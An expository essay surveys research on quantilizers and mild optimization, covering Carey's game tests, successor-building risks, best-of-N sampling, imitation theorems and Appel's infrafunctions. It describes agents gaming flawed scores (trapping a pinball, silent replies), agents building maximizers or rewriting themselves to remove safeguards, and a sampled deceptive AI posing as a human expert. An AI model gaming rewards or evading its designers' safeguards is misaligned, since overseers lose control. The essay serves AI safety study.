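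The assumption that an adversary places the hidden costs is a way to prepare for the worst when nobody knows where the harm is, though no such adversary exists. An agent built on this assumption will pass up some unusual actions that would have been harmless.

### Three games with flawed scores

LessWrong's entry describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, but Carey built approximate versions and tested them in three simple computer games, giving the agents a score that differed from the real aim. For each game, Carey took recordings of people playing, ranked them by the flawed score, and trained a neural network to imitate only the top fraction q. Carey compared this network with one that imitated all the recordings and with an agent trained to maximize the flawed score.

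| Game | Score the agent received | Real aim | Recordings | What the maximizer did | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | how far right the car is | reach the finish quickly | 901 | stayed on the right-hand hill | somewhat worse |
| Hopper | how far the robot leans forward | stay up and move forward | 3,835 | leaned forward and fell over | much better at q = 0.01, otherwise about the same |
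| Video Pinball | points | points, minus a penalty for trapping the ball | 380 | trapped the ball between two bumpers | somewhat worse |

The quantilizers beat the maximizers on the real aim in all three games, although the theory did not guarantee this. Carey reports in the abstract that quantilization outperformed the baselines, but quantilization clearly beat plain imitation in only one game.

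The quantilizers did best in Hopper, which the theory does not favor. Of the three games, only Video Pinball meets the condition on hidden benefits, since its penalty can lower the real score but never raise it. In Hopper and the other remaining game, the real score can be far above or below what one would expect from the agent's score, so the quantilizers had no guarantee.

Carey notes that the trained agents may fall short of the theory because they learn from a sample of human play instead of the full base distribution, and because the networks only approximate the quantilizer's probabilities. Small samples probably made this worse, since the top 1 percent of 380 pinball recordings is only about four games.

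The tests are modest evidence that copying people's better attempts avoids the worst results of a flawed score. No agent in these games could change its own code or build another agent, so the tests provide no evidence about successors.

### Why becoming a maximizer looks like a bad plan

In its announcement of Taylor's paper, MIRI raises the objection that a satisficer may build a maximizer, and suggests that quantilization might avoid this problem because maximizing "is not necessarily an effective way to quantilize." If delegating to a maximizer is bizarre under the base distribution, the quantilizer will avoid it even if doing so would yield the highest expected utility.

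In the definition's terms, a "bizarre" plan is one with a low base probability. In the car-painting example, building a maximizer was the highest-ranked plan, and the satisficer was free to choose it every time. If a person asked to paint a car would build a maximizer one time in a million, a 0.01-quantilizer would build one at most one time in 10,000, however highly it ranked the plan.

A quantilizer has only a small chance of building a maximizer. This is a real advantage over the satisficer, but it comes entirely from the base distribution. The quantilizer's rule treats building a maximizer like any other action, so the chance is not zero unless the base distribution rules that action out completely.

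Yudkowsky made a stronger claim in Arbital, that a quantilizer "isn't just as happy to rewrite itself as a maximizer" or to build a more powerful optimizer. This suggests that the agent would rate such a plan as worse, not just choose it rarely. His argument depends on a different version of the design, which compares outcomes with what would happen if the agent took a *null action* (roughly, doing nothing), whereas Taylor's quantilizer samples from a distribution over actions. Yudkowsky's version tries to bring about a random outcome from, say, the best 1 percent, without trying to narrow the choice further.

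The adversary now attaches hidden costs to outcomes, and it can make an outcome very bad if that outcome was improbable to begin with. Yudkowsky's claim then follows in four steps, here with the earlier budget of 0.02:

1. A powerful maximizer would steer toward one particular future. Suppose that this future has a one-in-a-million chance of coming about if the agent does nothing.
2. The adversary can give this future a hidden cost of 0.02 × 1,000,000 = 20,000 and stay within its budget.
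3. If the agent builds the maximizer, this future becomes nearly certain, so the plan has an expected hidden cost of nearly 20,000.
4. If the agent instead spreads its chances over the best 1 percent of outcomes, it makes no outcome more than 100 times as likely as before. Its expected hidden cost is at most 2.

Painting the car is worth at most 1 unit of utility, so a slightly better chance of success cannot make up for a possible loss of 20,000. The objection is to how sharply the plan narrows the future, so it applies whether the maximizer is a separate machine or the agent's own rewritten code. It would also apply if people often built maximizers, although that would remove the protection in the version with actions.

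The argument is plausible, but the proof about actions does not automatically extend to outcomes. A quantilizer can assign any probabilities to its own actions by randomizing, but it can bring about only the distributions of outcomes that its available plans would produce. Yudkowsky's entry does not define the outcome version precisely enough to prove anything about it.

The entry also describes a drawback, which is that the agent will hold back from making good outcomes likely if they are very improbable without its help. If a cure for some disease has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing while the agent does nothing, a 0.01-quantilizer over outcomes would raise that chance to at most one in 10,000, even if it knew how to make the cure. The limit that discourages the agent from building a maximizer also keeps it from doing most of what people might want a very capable agent to do.

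Yudkowsky treated stability as the main unsolved part of designing mild agents, meaning agents that do not optimize too hard. A clever enough person who wants to avoid unreasonable effort might build an AI to do the work because that is easier, and a mild agent could reason the same way. A good definition of mildness would count a successor's optimization against the agent that built it, so a mild agent could build an equally mild successor but not a hard optimizer.

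Taylor's own writing from the period is more reserved about self-modification. The abstract of the quantilizer paper does not mention it. In the 2016 agenda, Taylor and colleagues call quantilizers a promising direction and suggest building mildness into the agent's goal through suitable assumptions about an adversary. But they leave the problem of stopping systems from modifying themselves, or from moving their computation into the outside world, to separate research on removing the incentives to do so. If that research succeeded, they write, the problem of mild optimization would become much simpler, because designers could adjust a system's abilities until it was just good enough for its task, without worrying that it would acquire more resources and start maximizing.

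## How a quantilizer can come to build a maximizer

How well the base distribution keeps a quantilizer from building a maximizer depends on how improbable that plan is, how small q is, and how often the agent chooses.

### The chance on a single choice

Suppose that building a maximizer has the highest expected utility of all the agent's actions, as in the car-painting example, and a base probability of p. The quantilizer counts this action first. If p is no more than q, it counts all of it, and the action's probability is p/q. If p is more than q, the action fills the whole quota and the agent is certain to choose it. So

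chance of building a maximizer = min(1, p/q).

| Base probability of building a maximizer | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 | q = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| 0.000001 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

This follows arithmetically from the exact selection probabilities in Carey's definition of a quantilizer. Each tenfold cut in q makes the quantilizer ten times as likely to build a maximizer, until it is certain to do so. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they act in, compares choosing an acceptable risk level to turning a knob that seems to improve performance until the agent fails, possibly without warning.

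The formula assumes that the plan to build a maximizer ranks first. If better actions have a combined base probability of 0.05, a quantilizer with q = 0.05 or less samples only from those actions and never builds a maximizer. That could easily happen with simple tasks, where a maximizer isn't worth building. It is less likely with hard tasks, where a maximizer might find plans that the agent could not find itself. The figure p also has to cover every way of building a maximizer, not just one design.

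The rule doesn't favor successors that quantilize. Suppose the best action is building a maximizer, the second best is building another quantilizer, and each has a base probability of 0.0005. With q = 0.001, the agent picks each half the time. With q = 0.0005, it always builds the maximizer. *Embedded Agency* also argues informally that quantilization probably doesn't tile, because the agent has no special reason to preserve the algorithm when it improves itself or builds new agents.

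### How probable is the plan to begin with?

Nobody has measured p, so every claim about its size is an estimate. If the base distribution describes what people do, it includes no actions that delete the agent's own quantilizing step, because people aren't quantilizers. But it does include building new agents. For someone painting a car, p may be less than one in a million. An engineer scheduling an airline's flights would normally write an optimizer, so in that case p depends on which optimizers count as dangerous.

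A very accurate model of one person could also be too narrow to be useful. If it predicts with near certainty that the person will do one thing, the quantilizer has almost nothing to select from. Designers would want a wider variety of plans, which would include stranger ones.

At the other extreme, the base distribution could cover every possible strategy and favor short descriptions, so that a strategy specified by n bits has a probability of about 2^−n. A 2021 post in LessWrong's list of writings on quantilization argues that, with a distribution like this, a quantilizer is equivalent to a perfect optimizer that can output only a limited number of bits. If q is 2^−n, the limit is n bits, give or take a constant. The argument runs in both directions:

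- **The quantilizer does as well as the optimizer.** Take the best strategy that n bits can specify. Its base probability is about 2^−n. A quantilizer with a slightly smaller q will therefore choose that strategy or one at least as good.
- **The optimizer does as well as the quantilizer.** Use a fixed random-number program to generate a long list of strategies. About one in every 2^n belongs to the best 2^−n of all strategies, so one should turn up within the first few multiples of 2^n entries. The optimizer can specify it by its position in the list, which takes about n bits.

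A quantilizer with q = 0.001 is then about as powerful as a perfect optimizer that can answer ten yes-or-no questions. The post concludes that quantilizers are a failure, because MIRI researchers had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its inputs and outputs and were not satisfied with that approach.

The equivalence rests on a proof sketch that seems sound for base distributions of this kind. The verdict is a judgment, and it depends heavily on what the bits select from. In the replies to the post, one reader imagined a robot that people steer with a joystick to make coffee, succeeding about half the time. A quantilizer over the best quarter of their attempts is equivalent to an imitator of people plus an optimizer that outputs two bits. Two bits of selection among human attempts can't do much harm. But if the base distribution is random motor commands, nearly every action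 leaves the robot twitching on the floor. The designers would then need an extremely small q to get any coffee, which would give the optimizer a great many bits.

A preference for short descriptions also favors plans that build optimizers. Suppose, for illustration, that writing out every step of a cure for some disease takes 5,000 bits, while a program that searches for the cure takes 1,000. The search program then has 2^4000 times the base probability of the written-out cure. Jeremy Gillen, who works on agents that limit their own optimization, argued more generally in an online discussion that simple base distributions over policies don't clearly separate out the policies that create optimizers, so there is always a region at the top where "create an optimizer" has most of the probability.

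If Gillen is right, p/q is above one half for any q small enough to confine the agent to that region, but Gillen offered no calculation. The shortest search programs use brute force and would never finish a realistic task, and nobody knows how long the shortest practical optimizer is. Gillen's best guess at a remedy was to penalize policies that gain much more power than one would expect of the quantilizer.

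### A trained model as the base distribution

Since nobody can write down the probabilities of human actions, designers would probably have to train a model to predict them. Adam Jermyn examined this approach in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022). In his setup, designers train a language model on human writing and prompt it with a description of a good person who wants to accomplish some task. They then sample N answers and keep the one that scores best.

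This procedure, *best-of-N sampling*, approximates a quantilizer with q = 1/N. If the model produces some dangerous kind of answer with probability p, the chance of at least one among N samples is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.001, that is about 1 percent for 10 samples, 10 percent for 100 and 63 percent for 1,000. If such answers always score best, these are also the chances that the designers select one. The first two figures are close to p/q, the quantilizer's chance of selecting one. The third is lower than the quantilizer's 100 percent because 1,000 samples may include no dangerous answer.

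With one sample, Jermyn's system is about as safe as a random good person, and no more capable. With more samples, it can play a biologist on the best day of their life, or one more capable than any who is likely to exist. It can also play a deceptive AI that is pretending to be a good human biologist. This last case matters most for successors, because the agent can sample a dangerous optimizer from the model and follow its advice without having to build one. Jermyn did not know how to avoid this.

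Jermyn concluded that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its underlying model to the same extent that it is more powerful. It also takes a lot of computation, since 1,000 samples provide only about ten bits of selection. One reader objected to comparing a quantilizer with its underlying model, because quantilizers are supposed to be safer than systems that aren't based on a generative model at all. This reader worried more about unsafe training data than about filtering. Another suggested feeding the system's own outputs back into the model, so that its representation of a good biologist gradually improves. Jermyn thought this was better than asking directly for superhuman work, but found it plausible that a smooth path leads from an average human to a very dangerous model.

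Recent work on language models bears on the trade-off between power and safety. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that as N grows in best-of-N sampling, the selected answers can differ greatly from typical ones and be poor by the true standard of quality. It proposes lowering the scores of answers about which the scoring model is uncertain. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the exact trade-off between an answer's expected score and how far the system departs from its base model, and finds that best-of-N closely follows it in experiments. A cleverer sampling method would therefore gain little, at least if that measure of departure is the right one for safety.

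### A theorem about imitators

This leaves open whether a model of safe people would itself be safe. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) proved a result that comes close to a lower bound on p. They studied a close relative of quantilization, in which designers train an agent for reward but limit its *KL divergence* from a base model. KL divergence is the average logarithm of the factor by which the agent has changed each probability. A quantilizer never raises a probability by more than a factor of 1/q, so its divergence is at most ln(1/q).

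The base model in the theorem is an ideal Bayesian imitator. It considers every computer program that could be generating people's actions, and halves a program's initial weight for each extra bit of length. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Take any program that predicts the people well so far.
2. Pick a simple event that has never happened. One of the paper's examples of an event is the agent being about to do something that would probably send an email to the White House.
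3. Write a second program that behaves like the first until the event happens, and from then on searches for a policy with nearly the highest possible utility and follows it.
4. The second program is longer by some number of bits, Δ, so its initial weight is at least 2^−Δ times that of the first.
5. Since the event has never happened, both programs have predicted the data equally well, and no amount of data has changed that ratio.

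Once the event happens, the imitator therefore assigns a probability of at least about 2^−Δ to near-maximizing behavior, even if the people it learned from would never behave that way. If Δ were 20 bits, that probability would be about one in a million. A quantilizer choosing among whole policies with q at or below that probability would be certain to pick a near-maximizing one, so it would in effect become a maximizer without building anything.

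More training data helps very little. A larger dataset includes more of the simple events, so the simplest unprecedented event takes longer to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of this description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The theorem doesn't give a value for Δ in any real system, and nobody can run the ideal imitator. To test whether the mechanism occurs in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent on top of the language model Mixtral. The agent played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, so the agent learned to say nothing, and the student said nothing back. One group of agents had a divergence budget of 10, which allows an agent to follow a policy about 22,000 times as often as the base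 model would. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so the base model apparently made this simple behavior more probable than it is among people.

Silence is not a dangerous optimizer, and it was simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment is still a reason to think that p can be higher under a trained imitator than among the people it imitates.

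The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of programs that remain plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. With high probability, no action gets more probability than the real people give it. If they never build maximizers, p is zero. The probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remainder. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, and it wouldn't help if the people being imitated sometimes build maximizers.

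### Many small choices

A plan to build a maximizer can consist of ordinary steps. Suppose there are five: renting computers, collecting data, writing a training program, running it and connecting the result to the internet. At each point, a person would take the next step one time in ten, and the quantilizer ranks that step first because it leads to the maximizer. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 then takes every step with certainty. A person would complete the sequence with probability 0.1^5, or one time in 100,000, so the quantilizer makes it 100,000 times as likely.

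In general, n choices can multiply the probability of a sequence by (1/q)^n. A single choice among whole plans with q = 0.1 would have raised this plan's probability only from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000. To keep the total factor at 10 over five choices, the designers would have to raise q to about 0.63 for each. Over a hundred choices, they would need a q of about 0.98, and the agent would do little more than imitate its base distribution.

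This growth is the worst case. Taylor showed that it doesn't arise in a sequence of independent games whose hidden costs add up, because the 1/q ceiling then applies to each game and so to the total. But the steps here aren't independent, because renting computers does no harm unless the later steps follow.

Repetition can also defeat the safeguard more slowly. Suppose the agent gets a chance to build a maximizer every day and takes it with probability 0.01, as when p is 0.001 and q is 0.1. After 100 days, the chance that it has built one is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. For a person acting on the base distribution, the chance would be about 10 percent. Building a maximizer may be irreversible, so the low daily probability is not very reassuring.

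### Quantilizing over whole policies

An obvious repair is to quantilize once, over complete policies, and then follow the chosen policy to the end. Carey's game experiments fit the theory only if an "action" means a whole way of playing. *Quantilal control* does something similar for an agent that moves through a changing environment. Kosoy (2018) proved in *Computing an exact quantilal policy* that a computer can find the exact policy in polynomial time, meaning that the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

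The environment has a finite list of states, known probabilities of moving between them, and a reward for each state. The designers supply a reference policy, which plays the part of the base distribution. An adversary then attaches a hidden penalty to each state, limited only in that the reference policy must not expect to pay more than 1 in total. Kosoy showed that the best policy against this adversary maximizes

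expected reward − η × (largest ratio).

The ratio for a state is the share of time the agent spends there divided by the share the reference policy spends there, with later time counting less. The designers choose η, which sets the penalty for each increase in the largest ratio.

Suppose total reward lies between 0 and 1 and η is 0.01. Following the reference policy gives a ratio of 1 everywhere and a penalty of 0.01. Since no policy can gain more than 1 unit of reward over the reference, a ratio above 101 is never worth the penalty. If the reference policy spends a millionth of its time in states where a maximizer is running, the agent will spend at most about one ten-thousandth of its time in them. This bound is the same whether five steps or five hundred lead there, because the penalty depends on where the agent ends up. The penalty therefore provably fixes the compounding problem.

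The bound is still p/q, but p is now the share of time the reference policy spends with a maximizer running. If that share were 1 percent, the agent could have a maximizer running all the time. The designers also need a complete model of the environment whose states record whether a maximizer is present.

The agent must also not restart the calculation partway through. Suppose the reference policy reaches a large data center one time in a hundred and, once there, builds a maximizer one time in a hundred. If we treat these frequencies as shares of time, the reference share for a running maximizer is one in 10,000. An agent that can multiply reference shares by at most 100 is then limited to about 1 percent. But it can go to the data center as often as it likes, because the reference share for that is one in a hundred. If it recalculates there, with the data center as its starting point, the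 reference share for a running maximizer becomes one in a hundred, and the agent can build one with certainty. Kosoy's theorems cover an agent that keeps to its original policy, but they don't show that an agent able to rewrite itself would keep to it.

Gillen suggested a more practical method for agents that plan as they go. The designers first fix the probabilities of whole plans, and the agent then draws each action conditional on the ones it has already drawn. If the agent does this exactly, every complete plan gets the probability it should have, so nothing compounds from one action to the next. A reader of the proposal doubted that an agent could often split up the space of plans in this way without approximating.

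### Learning the safe distribution

Abram Demski proposed *recursive quantilization* in 2018 to address the possibility that nobody knows a safe base distribution. The agent could learn one, but learning means searching through candidates, and that search can go wrong in the same way as any other optimization, so the agent quantilizes it too. Quantilizing the search requires a safe distribution over candidate distributions, which the agent also has to learn, and so on at every level.

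Demski gave a more specific version in *Recursive Quantilizers II* (2020), in which a quantilizer selects question-answering systems. People supply an initial safe distribution over such systems and an initial way of scoring them, and the quantilizer uses both to make its selection. The process then draws two of the resulting systems independently, asks one for a better scoring rule and the other for a better safe distribution, and quantilizes again. It repeats this until another round changes nothing. No system judges itself, and people can label a system's code or its reasoning as bad.

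In this scheme, the agent mostly designs successors, and people's feedback influences which systems survive. However, the rule applies to how the process selects a system, not to how that system then acts. The process can therefore select a maximizer in any round, provided the maximizer scores well and the current safe distribution includes it.

Demski's own doubts are about how risk builds up over repeated rounds. If a safe distribution has a probability c of catastrophe, one round of quantilizing raises that probability to at most c/q. If each round then starts from a distribution as risky as the last round's output, the upper bound after n rounds is c/q^n. With c at one in a million and q at 0.1, the bound reaches 1 after six rounds and no longer rules anything out. A single bad scoring rule can also select a bad system, which then proposes the next scoring rule, and later steps may not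 correct the error.

Comments on the 2020 post propose sampling only systems close to the current one and requiring each round to improve on it. In one version, each round would have half the previous round's risk of catastrophe. If the first round's risk were 0.001, the total risk would be at most 0.002, however many rounds followed. But the existing systems would have to estimate that risk, and a single bad estimate could be catastrophic.

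Another commenter thought any such argument needs some property that each system reliably passes on when it modifies itself or makes a successor. As a modest candidate, the commenter suggested that the system fall back on a safe policy outside a list of approved situations, and that people lengthen the list over time. This makes the system much less useful, and it still requires every successor to keep the list.

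## The 2023 argument that randomizing agents can be stable

A quantilizer's random draw, like a list of approved situations, protects people only as long as each successor has a reason to keep it. A standard objection is that a capable agent has a reason to remove the random draw. In 2023 Alex Appel, who writes online as Diffractor, stated this objection as a theorem and then described a kind of objective to which it doesn't apply.

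### Why a utility function never favors chance

A *lottery* is a probability distribution over outcomes, or over the options that lead to them. A maximizer scores a lottery by its average utility. Appel's first proposition is that a lottery is optimal for a maximizer only if every option with positive probability is optimal. *Infrafunctions Proofs*, the companion to Appel's post, gives a short proof. If a lottery gives positive probability to an option that another option beats, moving that probability to the better option raises the average, so the lottery wasn't optimal.

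A maximizer almost never has a use for randomness, because actions rarely tie exactly for best. In the stock-trading example, the 0.1-quantilizer expects a profit of $385,000 from its random draw, while triggering a crash would bring in $5 million. By the agent's own utility function, deleting the random step is therefore worth more than $4.6 million.

A quantilizer doesn't choose its actions by maximizing that function, so it won't necessarily make the edit. But its designer is relying on a random draw that is a loss under the agent's own utility function. Taken at face value, the proposition threatens every safety proposal in which an agent acts at random, including proposals for agents that imitate humans. Appel replies that the proposition holds only for agents whose objective is a single utility function.

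### Scoring a lottery by the worst function in a set

An *infrafunction* is a set of utility functions. The agent gives each plan the lowest score it gets from any function in the set, then picks the plan with the highest score.

Suppose an agent can choose A, B or C, and its set contains two utility functions, V1 and V2.

| Choice | Utility by V1 | Utility by V2 | Score (the lower of the two) |
|---|---|---|---|
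| A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Toss a fair coin between A and B | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The coin toss scores strictly higher than any single option, even though A and B each score lower than C. The proof about maximizers fails here because moving probability to a better option can lower the score. If the agent moves 0.1 of probability from A to C, the lottery is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 4.4 by V1, so its score falls from 5 to 4.4.

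The worst function is the one that is worst for the lottery as a whole, judged before the coin lands. This matches Taylor's adversary, who sees the agent's probabilities but not its draw. Tossing the coin would not help if the errors in the agent's utility function could depend on how it landed.

A score of this kind is *concave*, which means that a mixture of two lotteries scores at least as high as the average of their scores. Appel proved a converse, that under some technical conditions every concave way of scoring lotteries is equivalent to taking the worst case over some set of utility functions. An agent that prefers to randomize for some other reason may therefore be acting as though it distrusted its utility function.

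Appel did not know which set corresponds to *softmax*, a common rule under which an action's probability grows exponentially with its utility. Softmax results from maximizing expected utility plus a bonus for entropy, a measure of how spread out the agent's choices are. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) had already characterized the reward changes that such a bonus guards against, which largely identifies the set. It did the same for penalties on KL divergence, the measure of departure from a base model that Cohen and colleagues studied.

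This breadth is also a reason for caution. In a discussion of related work, one reader pointed out that almost any method of restraining an optimizer can be recast as protection against some worst case. That protection matters only if the worst case resembles the errors a real agent is likely to have.

An agent can prefer randomizing without being literally pessimistic. Appel proved that the geometric mean of several non-negative utility functions is also an infrafunction. In the example, the coin toss scores √(5 × 5) = 5, option C scores √(4 × 4) = 4, and options A and B each score √(10 × 0) = 0. The ranking is the same, although the agent now averages the two functions instead of taking the lower one. Another researcher in the discussion prefers this interpretation, in which an agent favors mixtures because it can compromise between goals.

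### How quantilization follows from a limit on average error

For quantilization, the set contains every utility function that is close enough to the agent's own function, U, under the base distribution. More exactly, V belongs to the set if

the average of |U − V| under the base distribution ≤ ε.

An agent with this objective thinks its utility function is wrong in ways it can never correct. It believes the error is small on average over ordinary actions, and it believes nothing else about the true function.

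The scoring then works like the game against Taylor's adversary, with ε in place of the limit on expected hidden cost. An action with base probability p(a) can be up to ε/p(a) worse than U indicates. Under the worst function, the whole error falls on the action whose probability the lottery has raised by the largest factor, so the score is the expected value of U minus ε times that factor. Taylor had also written up this version by January 2016, in a post that LessWrong lists under quantilization. Appel credits the result to Taylor and Kosoy.

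In the trading example, with profits in millions of dollars and ε = 0.02, the scores are:

| Behavior | Expected U | Largest factor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always trigger the crash | 5.000 | 1,000 | −15.000 |
| Always do research | 0.500 | 16.9 | 0.161 |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.06 | 0.575 | 16.7 | 0.242 |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.1 | 0.385 | 10 | 0.185 |
| Imitate the base distribution | 0.084 | 1 | 0.064 |

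The quantilizer with q = 0.06, which mixes the crash with research, scores higher than either action alone, and no other behavior scores better. The agent would now count deleting the random draw as a loss, which it did not do under the ordinary utility function.

Taylor's original guarantee holds only if hidden costs are never negative. The limit on average error doesn't need this condition, because it counts errors in both directions. In the earlier case of equal hidden harms and benefits of 100 units, the average hidden cost is zero, but the average error is 100. Designers who set ε honestly would have to set it at 100 or more, which would make the agent much more careful.

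### From quantilizing to maximizing

Appel's new result replaces the plain average with a family of measures, one for each number p from 1 to infinity (this p is a setting, not a probability). The agent's set now contains every V for which

(average of |U − V|^p)^(1/p) ≤ ε.

A higher p counts large errors more heavily, so it leaves less room for a disastrous error on a rare action. The agent can then afford to optimize harder. Its best lottery gives nothing to actions below some threshold of utility and multiplies the base probability of every other action by an amount proportional to

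(utility − threshold)^(p − 1).

Take two actions with the same base probability, one 3 units above the threshold and the other 1 unit above it.

| p | Largest possible error on a one-in-a-million action | Odds of choosing the better action over the other |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 × ε | 1 to 1 |
| 2 | 1,000 × ε | 3 to 1 |
| 3 | 100 × ε | 9 to 1 |
| infinity | ε | always the better one |

When p is 1, the agent is a quantilizer and treats all actions above the threshold alike. When p is infinity, it maximizes U over the actions that have nonzero base probability. Maximizing is reasonable if the assumption is true, because then no such action can be more than ε worse than it looks.

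*Infrafunctions Proofs* proves the scoring rule for the whole family but derives the best lottery only at what it calls a "physics level of rigor". Taylor's separate proof covers quantilizers.

### Following through after the draw

An agent that wants to toss a coin may still want to ignore the result. Suppose the agent with options A, B and C plans to choose A on heads and B on tails. If the coin lands heads and the agent then scores its options from scratch, A gets 0 and C gets 4, so it switches to C. It would do the same on tails, so it would end up with C either way, worth 4, although following the plan was worth 5. An agent that foresaw this would have a reason to rewrite itself in advance.

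Appel's solution is a rule for updating the infrafunction. When the agent sees how events have gone so far, it keeps every utility function in its set but adjusts each one in two ways. It multiplies the utilities of the remaining options by the probability of getting to this point, and it adds what the function expects from the agent's plan in all the branches that didn't happen. After heads, with B planned for tails, the options look like this:

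| Choice after heads | By V1 | By V2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5 | ½ × 0 + ½ × 10 = 5 | 5 |
| B | ½ × 0 + ½ × 0 = 0 | ½ × 10 + ½ × 10 = 10 | 0 |
| C | ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2 | ½ × 4 + ½ × 10 = 7 | 2 |

When the coin lands heads, the agent follows through and takes A. It would have done well by V2 if the coin had landed tails, so after heads it can concentrate on V1.

The *dynamic consistency theorem* generalizes this. It takes as given an environment, a history of events so far, and a plan for every other branch. If the agent picks the rest of its behavior by the updated infrafunction, its overall plan scores at least as well, by the original infrafunction, as it would if the agent used any other objective. The other objectives include ordinary utility functions, so the agent never expects to gain by rewriting itself to maximize one. The proof is short because the updated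 score of any continuation equals the original score of the whole plan that contains it, so a continuation that maximizes the updated score also maximizes the original one.

The theorem partly solves the problem with restarting a calculation midway. In the earlier example, the reference policy reached a data center one time in a hundred and, once there, built a maximizer one time in a hundred. At the start, the agent has to allow for an error of up to 10,000 × ε on that outcome. If it restarted the calculation at the data center with the same ε, it would allow for only 100 × ε, and the maximizer would look far less dangerous. An agent that updates by Appel's rule still allows for 10,000 × ε.

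### The price of consistency

The update depends on what the agent would have done in branches that never happened. If the plan for tails had been A instead of B, the right choice after heads would change to B, even though the coin landed the same way and the same three options were available. Appel calls this dependence undesirable.

Economists had already found it in agents that are unsure about probabilities instead of utilities. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) considers an urn with 120 balls. Forty are black, and the rest are red or yellow in unknown proportions. Suppose the agent believes only that between 30 and 50 are red, and scores each bet by its worst case.

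- If yellow pays nothing, a bet on black wins with probability 40/120. A bet on red might win with a probability of only 30/120, so the agent prefers black.
- If yellow also pays, a bet on red wins with probability 80/120. A bet on black might win with a probability of only 70/120, so the agent prefers red.

Now someone draws a ball and tells the agent that it isn't yellow. The remaining choice is identical in the two cases, but an agent that sticks to its plan must bet on black in one and red in the other, so it has to remember what yellow would have paid. Hanany and Klibanoff show that any consistent rule for updating such preferences must, in general, depend on the agent's earlier choice or on the options it had. The need to remember such things therefore isn't specific to Appel's construction.

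Bade (2022) proves in *Dynamic Semi-Consistency* that an agent that strictly dislikes unknown probabilities can't both follow through on its plans and keep its preferences unchanged after an unrelated coin toss. Kelsey, Grant and Eichberger (2015) go further in *Randomization and dynamic consistency*, showing that dynamic consistency makes an agent indifferent to randomizing before the uncertainty resolves. Appel's agent strictly prefers its coin toss, so Appel's result must rest on a different notion of consistency from theirs. The agent can keep that preference because it still takes the other side of the coin into account.

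For a real agent, this means keeping track of a complete plan for every situation it might have met. One reader of Appel's post was uneasy about needing randomness and would have preferred a source of mild behavior that is easier to combine across parts of a system.

### Consistent, but not strictly stable

The theorem's "at least as well" allows ties. In the trading example, one utility function in the agent's set assigns the crash and research the same value, about 0.242, and every other action a lower one. This function subtracts about 4.76 from the value of the crash and about 0.26 from that of research, which uses up the allowed error of 0.02. A maximizer of this function is indifferent between the two actions. If it happened to trigger the crash one time in sixty, it would behave exactly like the quantilizer and score just as highly under the infrafunction.

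Bade proves a general version for agents that are unsure about the world. Whatever a consistent agent chooses, some expected utility maximizer could have chosen it too. In the terms used here, Appel's design is reflectively consistent because it approves of successors with the same objective, but it is not reflectively stable because it can also approve of successors with different objectives.

These exceptions do little harm by the agent's own standard. If the agent foresaw that a maximizer would break the tie the wrong way and always trigger the crash, it would reject that maximizer, which would score −15. Similarly, Everitt and colleagues found that plain maximizers make only changes that are harmless by their current utility function. In both models, results depend only on how the agent behaves, so nothing in the environment can reward or punish it simply for holding a particular objective.

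### Gillen's objection

Jeremy Gillen liked infrafunctions but thought Appel was wrong about why they help. In Gillen's view, most of the difficulty of achieving stability is hidden in the assumption that the average error is at most ε.

Gillen counts an agent as stable if it almost never follows a plan that gets around its own safeguard, for example by building an optimizer that doesn't randomize. Suppose the error bound holds with ε = 0.02, and building a certain maximizer would do 20,000 units of harm that U omits. The maximizer's base probability can then be at most 0.02/20,000, or one in a million, because otherwise this harm alone would push the average error above 0.02. By the p/q rule, an ordinary 0.01-quantilizer builds it at most one time in 10,000. So given the bound, an agent that quantilizes once over whole policies is stable in Gillen's sense without an infrafunction. An agent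 that acts in several steps can get the same protection by drawing each action conditional on its earlier ones.

Now suppose the bound is false. People in the agent's position would build the maximizer one time in a hundred, but the designers still set ε at 0.02. The true average error is at least 0.01 × 20,000 = 200, but the agent allows for a loss of at most 0.02/0.01 = 2 from building the maximizer. If U assigns 5 to the maximizer and 0.5 to everything else, always building it scores 5 − 2 = 3, which is more than any alternative can score. The infrafunction agent builds the maximizer every time, and so does a 0.01-quantilizer.

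I think Gillen is right about this. The infrafunction agent in the example never abandons its objective, and the dynamic consistency theorem holds for it throughout. But the theorem also implies that the agent will keep a wrong value of ε just as it would keep a right one, much as a maximizer keeps a mistaken utility function.

Gillen also doubted that dynamic consistency has much to do with stability. That seems too strong, because keeping the same objective is one part of surviving self-modification. An agent that restarted its calculation at the data center could lose its protection even if the original bound was true. Gillen's own method of conditional draws avoids that restart as long as the agent sticks to it, and Appel's theorem gives a reason why an agent able to rewrite itself would do so.

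### Where a trustworthy base distribution could come from

A commenter replied to Gillen that every quantilizer acts as though it believed the error bound, so perhaps every quantilizer is stable. The commenter then realized this was a mistake, because a quantilizer can act as though the bound holds when it doesn't. For example, the base distribution might consist of actions that turn the agent into something else. Gillen agreed that simply assuming the bound seems wrong.

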